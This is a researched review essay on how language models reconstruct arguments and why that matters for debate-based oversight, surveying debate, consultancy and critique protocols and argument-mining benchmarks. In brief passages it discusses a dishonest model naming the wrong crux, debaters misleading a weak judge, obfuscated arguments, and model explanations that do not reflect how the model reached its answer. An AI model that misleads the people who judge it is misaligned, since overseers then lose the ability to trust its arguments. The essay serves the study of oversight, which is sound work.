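# Argument reconstruction by language models as a foundation for debate-based oversight

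## Argument reconstruction and its place in debate-based oversight

Argument reconstruction means restating a passage of prose as an explicit argument with premises, inferences and a conclusion, including any parts the author left unstated. Teachers of critical thinking set it as an exercise, and researchers now have language models do it. Debate-based oversight is a group of methods for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. In these methods, AI systems argue over an answer, or criticise it, in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Argument reconstruction matters here because the participants have to read each other's arguments, and a critic that misreads one may refute a claim that nobody made.

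### The parts of an argument

Suppose someone planning a day out says, "We shouldn't count on the 7:40 bus tomorrow. It's a public holiday. Besides, the stop is a mile away and Nina has hurt her knee." Here is one reconstruction of the argument.

1. Tomorrow is a public holiday.
2. The 7:40 bus does not run on public holidays. (unstated)
3. The stop is a mile away.
4. Nina has hurt her knee.
5. Nina is coming too, and cannot walk a mile on a hurt knee. (unstated)
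6. So we should not count on the 7:40 bus tomorrow.

Lines 1 to 5 are premises, and line 6 is the conclusion they support. Premises 1 and 2 are linked, meaning they support the conclusion only together. The holiday is a reason to avoid the bus only if it affects the bus. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are linked in the same way. The two groups are convergent, since each would support the conclusion without the other.

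A friend replies that the bus company changed its timetable in May and the 7:40 now runs every day. This is an objection to premise 2. If the friend is right, premise 1 no longer supports anything, but the point about Nina's knee still holds, and perhaps the conclusion does too. (Someone could also object to the conclusion itself, or to the step that leads to it.) But the speaker never stated premise 2, and may have meant that buses are packed on public holidays, in which case the timetable change is irrelevant.

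*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) places reconstruction between identifying an argument and evaluating it. A reconstruction should be valid, meaning that the premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion, and faithful, meaning that it keeps the author's content and intent without distorting or adding anything. Validity is easier to achieve than faithfulness, because informal logicians can make almost any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Ryu and colleagues use this device for arguments that rest on samples or analogies. If the reconstruction above had read "no buses run on public holidays", it would still have been valid, but it would have been unfaithful because it attributed a much broader claim to the speaker, which a single holiday service could refute.

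### The oversight problem

Developers shape a language model partly by rating what it produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people score or rank answers, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) start from this danger in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of giving accurate feedback on work that the judge could not have produced. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the problem extends to a system's explanations, because people may be unable to tell whether its justification is valid.

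*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. For the easiest tasks, a person can do the task and the system can imitate them. For harder tasks, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. For still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point it out. That criticism may itself be hard to judge, so somebody has to point out any flaw in the criticism, and so on.

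*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper and its code. The agent will have made many small decisions along the way, and perhaps nobody told it, for instance, not to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work hard to check directly.

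Ordinary users face a smaller version of this whenever a chatbot gives them an argument they could not have constructed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that such a user can question one premise, ask for support for one inference, offer a counterexample or request a test, rather than accept the whole argument as given. They also warn that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The user can check only the written argument, which is also all that argument reconstruction is meant to recover.

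### How debate, consultancy and critique run

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treated this claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

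Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, usually far too big to show to a person, and the debate follows only one path through it. If both agents play well, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

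An analogy with complexity theory gave the proposal much of its appeal. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If H answers the question q alone, it can handle only problems that are easy to solve (the class P). If an agent may submit a piece of evidence x for H to check, the reach extends to problems whose solutions are easy to check (NP). Add an opponent who may respond with any y, and Alice wins exactly when

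∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has an opening that survives every response. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy only.

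Michael and colleagues turned the game into an experimental procedure with people and a language model as debaters. The judge first records how likely each of two answers seems. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns, with the judge updating the probabilities each time, until the judge ends the debate. The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. This score rewards honest probabilities and discourages prolonging the debate needlessly.

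The same researchers introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate. One expert, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. The judge may question the consultant and decides when to stop. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and they double its length limit so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a lone expert may be arguing for something false. A consultant that has to lie on half of all questions is arguably too weak a comparison. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person evaluating a single chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

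A critique protocol is simpler than either. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI built one version, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). A model answers a question, and then a model is given the question and answer and writes a critique, a short statement of something wrong with the answer. A person judges whether the critique is valid and helpful, and a model can then use the critique to revise the answer. In one example, the question asks for a summary of a story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The story's ending, which thanks "Minecraft Steve", supports this point.

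The protocol assumes that checking a flaw takes less skill than finding one. Saunders and colleagues also used artificial tasks in which this is easy to see. For example, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula may take a lot of searching, but once a critic names a clause that the proposed values violate, anyone can confirm the violation in seconds.

Recent work has brought critique and debate closer together. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The experimenters don't assign either debater a position to defend.

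### Where reconstruction enters

In the vacation debate, "Bali" becomes an argument only when the judge fills in the reasons that Bali is warm, the traveller wants warmth, and the traveller can get there. Alice's remark about the passport works because it challenges the last of these, an unstated premise. To make it, she had to see what Bob's answer assumed as well as what he had said. Bob's response that an expedited passport takes two weeks also relies on an unstated premise, since it helps him only if departure is more than two weeks away. If Alice overlooks this, she loses a debate she might have won, and a judge who overlooks it may award Bob the point without good reason.

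The critic must also state the premise fairly. If Alice used her turn to show that Bali is expensive, she would be refuting a claim Bob never relied on. Bob can point this out in a debate, but in a protocol that runs from answer to critique to verdict, he gets no further turn, and the judge has to notice the misreading without his help.

The judge must also work out what follows when a premise fails, which depends largely on whether the premises are linked or convergent. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. That rule keeps debates short. It is right for linked premises, where one failure defeats the whole group. It looks wrong for the bus example, where Nina's knee would still be a reason not to take the bus even if the timetable were fine. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem in arguments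 that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They added that such debates would need to be tested in experiments before anyone could trust them.

### Does debate need reliable reconstruction?

One reason to reconstruct arguments before judging a debate comes from Ryu and colleagues, who write about critical thinking in general. They put reconstruction before evaluation because a reader can assess premises one by one only after establishing what they are. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, come close to building this into a protocol. They argue that a weak judge cannot reliably settle a whole dispute between two stronger models. Their two models therefore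 look for the "crux", a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion that accounts for the mismatch between the two arguments. They write the crux as c = g(m₁, m₂), a function of the two models' messages. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and the judge sees the result.

Jiang and colleagues support this with a theorem that the judge does at least as well under this procedure as under debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence tracks the truth reasonably well. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that a judge with no ability chooses between two disputed answers at random, so any procedure that gets the models to agree on the truth more often will appear to do well. The function g depends on argument reconstruction, because a model that extracts the wrong crux will direct the discussion to a point that doesn't affect the disagreement.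 Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, but a dishonest model would have a strong incentive to name the wrong crux.

The opposite position is that debate doesn't need a separate reader of arguments, because each debater states its own argument and can correct an opponent who garbles it, and the judge rules only on a small point at the end. In a mathematical example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many below half of it. If her total is wrong, at least one of her counts for the two halves is wrong too. Bob says which, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. For numbers up to about a million, this takes about twenty rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number.

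Irving and colleagues extended the idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice must name the first mistake, and the debaters narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge may be able to see that the inference follows without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. They also worried that a judge might be able to follow any three statements of a debate but not all hundred.

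The newest version, from Li and colleagues, is more exact. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining them, such as requiring all or a majority to be true. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is sound, the rule is a majority of 99 published papers, and she says that 66 papers support the assumption. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could make her claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

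If Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice must defend it by breaking it down further, and the human judge sees only the final piece. With a one-in-four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each of three levels, Bob reaches a false final piece at least once in 64 attempts on average, so the protocol repeats the game many times. To read Alice's whole tree, with 99 branches at every level, the judge would have to check 970,299 final pieces.

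This answers part of the case for reconstruction, because the rules require Alice to list her premises and nobody has to extract them from her prose. But Li and colleagues also require that a person can easily verify that the sub-claims settle the claim under the agreed rule. Arithmetic guarantees this in the primes example, but with the 99 papers, somebody has to decide whether a majority of the literature is the right test and whether the list omits a premise, such as that the papers studied comparable data. These judgments are the same work as reconstructing an argument, done in smaller pieces.

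Judging even a small part of an argument may be difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the assumptions that any safety argument based on debate needs. Another is that there are no obfuscated arguments, meaning arguments with a flaw that no participant can feasibly locate.

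On balance, the second position seems right to hold that debate does not need a model that can reconstruct any passage from scratch. It still needs debaters who can spot what an opponent's argument takes for granted, and a judge who can tell whether the argument's parts together support its claim.

### Two scores: F1 and kappa

Researchers mostly measure such abilities by comparing a model's output with labels that people have supplied. F1 combines two proportions, the share of the model's outputs that are right (precision) and the share of the right items that the model found (recall). Say a passage contains ten premises and a model lists eight, of which six are right. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is

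2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Elasky and colleagues use it for judges because accuracy would make a judge that always gives the same verdict look better than it is. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves every one, its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its F1 is 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44, or 44 in papers that multiply the score by 100.

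Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 pairs of sentences as "support" or "attack" and agree on 80 of them. Each used "support" 70 times and "attack" 30 times. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

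(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure also matters for interpreting F1, because a model that scores poorly against one of these annotators may be making the same choices as the other.

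## Extracting claims and the relations between them

The bus argument was short enough to analyze by eye, but a longer passage requires first finding the statements that matter and working out how they connect. Researchers in argument mining, the field that extracts arguments from text automatically, divide this work into four tasks, which Das, Vaibhav and colleagues (2025) set out in *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction*. A system marks the spans of text that belong to the argument, labels each span as a claim or a premise, decides which spans are related to which others, and labels each link as support or attack. In the bus example, "It's a public holiday" is a span, and it supports the span "We shouldn't count on the 7:40 bus tomorrow". The word "Besides" lies outside every span, although it signals a separate reason.

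The same statement can be a claim supported by one premise and a premise for another claim, so annotators need a rule for labeling it. In the most widely used dataset, AAEC, which contains 402 student essays, annotators marked each essay's thesis as a "major claim", its main points as "claims" and the reasons for those points as "premises". In a dataset of consumer comments on debt collection, annotators used five other labels, including "fact", "testimony" and "policy". A system's score depends partly on how well it follows the labeling rules of the dataset it is tested on.

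### One prompt or several, prompting or training

The simplest method is to give a language model the passage and ask for the whole structure at once. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, argue that when models do this with a long text, they often lose track of its structure. They also think the request is too vague, because people can represent the same argument in several ways. They instead use a pipeline with a separate prompt for each step. A person can inspect or replace any step, but mistakes in earlier steps carry over to later ones.

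Researchers also have to choose between prompting an existing model and training it further on annotated examples (fine-tuning). Prompting needs little or no annotated data. Fine-tuning teaches the model the annotators' habits, including where they begin and end a span, but those habits may not help much with other kinds of text.

### A pipeline applied to one argument

Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a passage about a college. In it, a teacher will have to pass all the students, because any who failed would drop out and the board does not want to lose their fees. Things could be different if the college put academic merit first, but it clearly doesn't, since the director has warned a departmental meeting that balancing the books is the absolute priority this semester.

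The model begins by listing the components of the argument and leaving out everything else. Two optional steps tidy the list. One merges components that repeat each other or belong to a single line of thought, and the other rewrites each component so that it makes sense alone. In shortened form, the result is:

1. The teacher must pass every student.
2. Students who fail will drop out.
3. The board does not want to lose their fees.
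4. Things would be different if academic merit came first.
5. Academic merit does not come first at this college.
6. The director said that financial balance is the absolute priority.

Rewriting tidied the second line and also corrected an error. The English version of the passage refers to students "failing to drop out of the course", which is the opposite of what the argument needs. A system that only copied text would have kept the error.

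The model next picks the main conclusion, here statement 1. It then receives the full text, the list and that conclusion, and returns the components that support or attack it. Each of those components joins a queue and becomes the target in turn, so the model only has to find the premises for one statement at a time. On a natural reading, statements 2 and 3 support statement 1, and statement 6 supports statement 5. Statement 4 is harder to place because it describes a way the conclusion could have been false, which statement 5 then rules out.

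To prevent circular arguments, the model may not choose a component it has already processed. An optional check then attaches any remaining components. If two of these are premises for each other, the system merges them.

Further optional steps add detail. The model decides whether premises are linked or convergent. Statements 2 and 3 are linked, because the threat of students leaving matters only if the board wants their fees. (The published diagram's caption calls such premises "convergent", which contradicts the paper's own definition.) The model then supplies unstated premises, here that the board will act to prevent students from failing and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. It also checks whether each attack is an undercut, which means an attack on an inference rather than a statement. Finally, the system deletes any direct link that duplicates a longer path between the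 same two statements, and draws the diagram.

The model chooses the main conclusion first and works outwards from it, so a wrong choice can misplace everything else. The system also cannot handle a passage that leaves its conclusion unstated.

### Results on textbook arguments

Pirozelli and colleagues first tested the pipeline on 42 arguments from a Brazilian textbook by Marcus Sacrini, who had diagrammed each of them. The arguments are short, averaging 332 characters. The researchers generated graphs with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but published one set of scores with no breakdown by model.

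One annotator compared the graphs with the book's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording. The main conclusion was right in 92.5 per cent of cases. The spans had a precision of 80.3, a recall of 72.9 and an F1 of 75.7. Many mismatches arose because the pipeline merged two sentences that Sacrini kept apart, and either treatment could be correct. Links between statements were right 80.6 per cent of the time, but that figure excludes arguments where the graph and the diagram had fewer than two statements in common, which are the cases where extraction went worst.

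Two other annotators rated each graph from 1 to 3. The average ratings were 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness. Unstated premises averaged 2.86, the sorting of premises into linked and convergent 2.85, and undercuts 2.90, although only eight arguments contained undercuts.

These are good results on fairly easy material. Textbook authors tend to choose passages with a clear argument structure, and one of the 42 is a famous argument by David Hume, which the models may have seen analysed in training. The structures the models produced also varied considerably from run to run. The researchers scored one run per model, and suggest that generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent might work better.

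### Results on essays and medical abstracts

The second test used AAEC and AbstRCT, a collection of abstracts from medical trials. The researchers switched off most of the optional steps so that the output would fit the existing annotations. They compared their results with those of a system that Morio and colleagues trained for this task in 2022. All scores below are F1 out of 100.

| System | Essays: spans | Essays: relations | Abstracts: spans | Abstracts: relations |
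|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted pipeline | 33.0 | 0.34 | 59.7 | 19.3 |
| Prompted pipeline, given the correct spans | – | 22.7 | – | 46.2 |
| Trained system from 2022 | 85.2 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 38.7 |

The 0.34 is out of 100. By this measure, the pipeline recovered almost none of the relations in the essays, although it found four in five of the links it was scored on in the textbook.

Much of the contrast comes from the scoring rule, which counts a span only if it exactly matches the annotators' span. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*. One essay sentence begins "Personally, I think the government should fund the deprived", but the annotated claim starts at "the government". A system that returned the whole sentence would get no credit, even though its answer would not mislead a reader.

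Span errors also lower the relation score, because a relation counts only if the spans at both ends are right. A system that matches a third of the spans will match both ends of only about one relation in nine, even before it makes any mistakes about the links themselves. For the abstracts, a rough estimate that multiplies the span score by itself and then by the relation score with correct spans gives 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.46, or about 17 out of 100, close to the actual score of 19.3. For the essays, the same calculation gives about 2.5, which is very low but still several times the actual 0.34.

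An appendix to the paper suggests that inexact span boundaries account for the rest of the loss. Pirozelli and colleagues rescored the spans, accepting partial overlap with the annotators' text. The F1 for essays, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.82 when 60 per cent overlap was enough. It fell sharply when the rule required more than 90 per cent, and approached zero when the match had to be perfect. That last result is hard to reconcile with the 33.0 in the main table. But if exact matches were that rare, one would expect a relation score near zero.

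Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding the spans is the main bottleneck. The results on the abstracts support this, since supplying the correct spans raised the relation score from 19.3 to 46.2. That is higher than the older system's 38.7, but the comparison is unfair because the older system had to find its own spans. The older system still scores higher on macro-F1, at 33.9 to 23.5.

The explanation is incomplete for the essays. With every span supplied, the pipeline reached 22.7, less than half the score of a system that had to find the spans itself. The essays are much longer than the abstracts, which probably made the links harder to find. The annotation convention may also have lowered the score. AAEC contains 3,832 premises and 3,832 relations, and no component has more than one outgoing relation. This suggests that the annotators drew a relation from each premise and none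 from an essay's claims to its thesis. The pipeline routinely attaches claims to the thesis, so it may have lost marks for links that most readers would accept. The published scores don't show how many of its errors are of this kind.

### Trained extractors

Systems trained on the essays do much better under the same exact-span rule. Das and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large, a small open model, to build the argument structure as it goes through a paragraph. The model copies the text, marks where each span starts and ends, and links each finished span to the most closely related earlier one. It scored 87.8 for spans and 62.7 for relations labeled with the right type, compared with 85.0 and 55.2 for Morio and colleagues' system.

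On 731 consumer comments, the same method scored 73.8 for spans but only 35.8 for relations. These comments are less orderly than essays. Their 4,931 components have 1,220 relations between them, and a component may support several others. Good relation scores on student essays are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will find relations in arguments that people write without a teacher's template.

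Elguendouze and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to reproduce a text with tags around its claims and premises. They scored each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so misplacing a boundary by one word lowers the score only slightly, and their figures are not comparable with exact-span scores. The fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 0.893 on the essays, 0.709 on transcripts of US presidential debates and 0.562 on informal web writing. With prompting but no fine-tuning, the model scored 0.11 on the essays, or 0.20 when the prompt included one worked example.

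The prompted model's low scores partly reflect poor copying, since it preserved only 33 per cent of the text without an example and 55 per cent with one. The fine-tuned model also altered about 8 per cent of its text, and the main scoring method leaves out passages that no longer line up with the original. When the researchers realigned the texts and counted those passages, the score for essays fell from 0.893 to 0.845. They chose small, older models to isolate the effect of their training method. Their results show that fine-tuning helps such models a great deal, but are little evidence of how well a leading model of 2026 would do with the same prompt.

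Models learn to link statements more easily when they are given the statements. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on labelling pairs of arguments as support, attack or no relation. The model scored 28.3 per cent with no examples and 36.0 per cent with a few. Fine-tuning on this task raised the score to 87.2 per cent, and training on eight argument tasks together gave 88.3 per cent. The test contained equal numbers of each label, but most pairs of statements in real text have no direct relation, so a system has many more chances to report a relation where none exists.

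The gains were also narrow. The version trained only on relations scored 50.8 per cent at telling claims from premises, down from the original model's 73.5 per cent with no examples. Joint training avoided this drop.

### ArgBench and transfer to new tasks

The broadest test so far is *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026), which puts 33 existing datasets into a common format and covers 46 tasks. Sixteen of the tasks belong to argument mining, and the rest cover the perspective and quality of arguments, reasoning about them and writing them. The researchers tested eleven models by prompting. They also fine-tuned eight of the models on all the tasks but one, then tested them on the task left out.

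GPT-4.1 scored highest on argument mining, with an average macro-F1 of 0.597 when the prompt included four examples. It scored 0.536 without examples and 0.542 when asked to reason step by step. The best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.527. These averages combine tasks with two possible answers, such as support or attack, with tasks that require a system to divide up a whole document, so 0.597 does not mean that GPT-4.1 analysed 60 per cent of arguments correctly.

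Unit segmentation, or dividing the document into units, was especially hard. On a collection of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without fine-tuning, and the best model fine-tuned for the task, Mistral-22B, reached only 0.270. Under the prompt, a unit could be a clause, a sentence, several sentences or something in between, yet only exact matches with the annotators' units counted. No one could infer the annotators' boundaries from that instruction, so a low score may reflect an unclear task as much as poor reading.

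Transfer to new tasks was also weak. Mistral-22B scored 0.167 on segmentation after training on the other 45 tasks, and every model did better when trained on segmentation itself. The same was true of writing counterarguments, but the best models lost only about 0.02 on detecting personal attacks.

*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) had already raised this worry about earlier systems, claiming in its subtitle that state-of-the-art models "learn datasets, not arguments". It examines whether success on one benchmark carries over to others, and whether models may be relying on shortcuts such as a dataset's topic words. Ajjour and colleagues report that the study found limited transfer, though it did not include large language models. Their own results suggest that larger models have not removed the problem. Arguments in oversight will often be about unfamiliar subjects, so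 a high score on the essays is weaker evidence than it seems that extraction will work there.

### Using debate to label components and relations

Some researchers have tried to improve extraction without training by having models argue about the labels. In *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) used this approach to label argument components. Two agents defend competing labels for a span and a judge decides. On the student essays, the method reached a macro-F1 of 85.7, only 0.8 points above the strongest single-agent method, which scored 84.9.

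In a follow-up, *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) applied the method to relations, supplying the models with the correct spans. A "manager" model estimates how likely it is that one statement supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. Two debaters then defend the two most likely labels for two rounds. The judge reads the transcript and is told to answer "none" if neither side has grounded a relation in the text. The manager and debaters were Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, whereas in the oversight proposals the judge is weaker than the debaters.

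Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 13. The resulting macro-F1 was 0.561, below the 0.578 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. The manager was usually right when it was confident, and debating those pairs gave one side a chance to mislead the judge with a plausible case for the wrong label.

Restricting debate to the 332 least certain pairs worked better. It corrected 84 labels, turned 48 correct labels into errors and reached a macro-F1 of 0.585. The advantage over the single model is small, and Baba and Chudziak did not test its statistical significance. They also appear to have chosen the certainty cut-off by comparing results on the test essays, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

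The same experiment shows a weakness of training on scarce examples. Two versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, had only 160 attacking pairs to learn from, and their F1 for attacks was 0.07 and 0.17, against 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt. The fine-tuned models were better at recognising pairs with no relation, but that does not make up for missing attacks when reading a disputed argument, because a missed attack can make an objection look like part of the author's case or disappear altogether. The test essays contained only 42 attacks, so these figures are rough.

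### Which errors would mislead a reader

Many of the errors in these tests are differences of convention, such as whether a claim includes "Personally, I think", whether two sentences on the same point form one component or two, or whether a statement in the middle of a chain is labelled "claim" or "premise". These differences rarely matter. Sometimes the reference annotation is itself doubtful. In an example from Elguendouze and colleagues, the annotators didn't mark a writer's statement that every child deserves equal access to education. A fine-tuned model reasonably tagged it as a claim, which counted as an error.

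In the same passage, the model also wrongly tagged "As a former educator" as a separate claim. In another output, it cut "you just don't want to raise taxes on people" short after "raise". Exact-span scoring counts this as no worse than including "Personally, I think", but it leaves a claim with no content. The model also changed "least restrictive environment" to "less restrictive environment", which is a weaker demand that a critic would need to answer differently.

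Errors in the relations are usually more serious. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could classify arguments as for or against a thesis. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 91.9 per cent of arguments from debate websites and 78.0 per cent of sentences about eight controversial topics, where "no argument" was a third option. Combining the answers to several differently worded prompts typically raised a model's score by 2 to 8 percentage points, so some answers depended on the prompt's wording.

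The models' shared mistakes included missing implied criticism, misreading complicated structures, and matching an argument to the wrong claim. For example, many readers would take the teacher passage as a complaint, although the writer never says that the board is wrong to put money first. A model that missed the tone might classify the passage as a defence of the board's policy.

Someone who relied on that reading would have the author's position backwards, even if every span were marked perfectly. Choosing the wrong main conclusion is similarly harmful. If a system took the director's priorities to be the point of the passage, it would treat the teacher's predicament as a mere illustration, and an objection to the predicament would seem to leave the argument intact. Conversely, if the system invented a link, a critic might refute a statement and believe that this undermined a conclusion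 the author never based on it.

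## Following multi-step inferences

A critic who refutes one statement in an argument still has to work out which other statements depended on it. A list of claims doesn't show this, and neither does a list of premise-conclusion pairs, because it leaves out whether two premises support a conclusion together (linked) or separately (convergent). Argumentation theorists also recognise serial arguments, in which the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next, and divergent arguments, in which one premise supports several conclusions.

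### What a failed premise takes with it

The bus argument contains all four structures if the speaker adds, "So let's book a taxi. Oh, and the café will be shut." Here it is again, with the points about Nina's knee combined into one.

1. Tomorrow is a public holiday.
2. The 7:40 bus does not run on public holidays. (unstated)
3. Nina cannot walk the mile to the stop.
4. So we should not count on the 7:40 bus.
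5. So we should book a taxi.
6. And (because of the holiday) the café will be shut.

The symbols below come from *CHECKWHY* (2024), a benchmark for checking causal claims, with a second arrow added to the serial row to show the chain.

| Structure | Symbols | Where it occurs | If a premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | P₁ ∧ P₂ → C | 1 and 2 support 4 | Without 2, the holiday is no reason for 4 |
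| Convergent | P₁ ∨ P₂ → C | The holiday and Nina's knee each support 4 | Without 2, Nina's knee still supports 4 |
| Serial | P → C → D | 4 supports 5 | If 4 loses all its support, 5 loses its support too |
| Divergent | P → C₁/C₂ | 1 supports both 4 and 6 | Without 1, 6 has no support and 4 has one reason left |

A statement that loses its support may still be true. A taxi, for example, may be a good idea for reasons nobody mentioned. Two independent reasons usually make a stronger case than one, and a listener might accept 4 only because of both, so the symbol ∨ understates how much losing one convergent premise can matter.

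Someone who mistook the holiday and Nina's knee for linked premises would think that the new bus timetable had also defeated the argument for the taxi. This mistake is easy to make. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, note that it is often unclear in real texts whether premises are linked or convergent, and they leave the distinction to a later stage of analysis.

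### The Argument Reasoning Tasks benchmark

The largest test of whether models can follow these structures is the Argument Reasoning Tasks (ART) benchmark, from *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025). It has 112,212 multiple-choice questions in 16 tasks. The questions come from seven collections of arguments that people had already annotated: student essays, short argumentative texts, consumer comments, computer graphics papers, medical abstracts, US election debates and a British political talk show.

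Each question presents a piece of an annotated argument with one or two statements removed from its structure. The model has to pick the missing statements from lists of five options. It also sees the original passage, which still contains them, so the question tests whether the model can place a statement in an argument rather than supply a premise that nobody wrote.

In one sample question, the passage complains about how airlines announce delays. The model is given the premise that the electronic boards are updated minute by minute and has to choose the conclusion it directly supports. The correct answer is that notification isn't much of a problem at most airports. One wrong option is that forcing airlines to notify people more often won't fix anything. The writer believes this too, but supports it differently.

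The researchers report that GPT-4o's average F1 scores were 54.4 on serial questions, 49.5 on linked, 52.6 on convergent and 27 on divergent. They conclude that language models cannot understand argumentative structures, and that the models do worse than random guessing on slightly harder structures.

### What guessing would score

Gemechu and colleagues take 20 per cent as the chance level throughout, since each list has five options. But five of the 16 tasks require two answers from two separate lists, and a correct response must include both. Someone guessing would get both right with probability

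1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25,

or 4 per cent. This changes how some of the results look. On choosing two convergent premises, GPT-4o scored 32.2 and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 42.0, which are about eight and ten times the chance level. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 18.7. The paper describes this as worse than random, but it is more than four times what guessing would achieve.

The four structures also contain different proportions of two-answer tasks, so their averages are not directly comparable. The table below gives the score expected from guessing on each mix of tasks. It also gives a simple average of GPT-4o's scores on the individual collections, because the published averages don't match those scores.

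| Structure | Published average | Average over collections | Without graphics papers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 54.4 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 17.3 |
| Linked | 49.5 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 14.7 |
| Convergent | 52.6 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 12.0 |
| Divergent | 27.0 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 14.7 |

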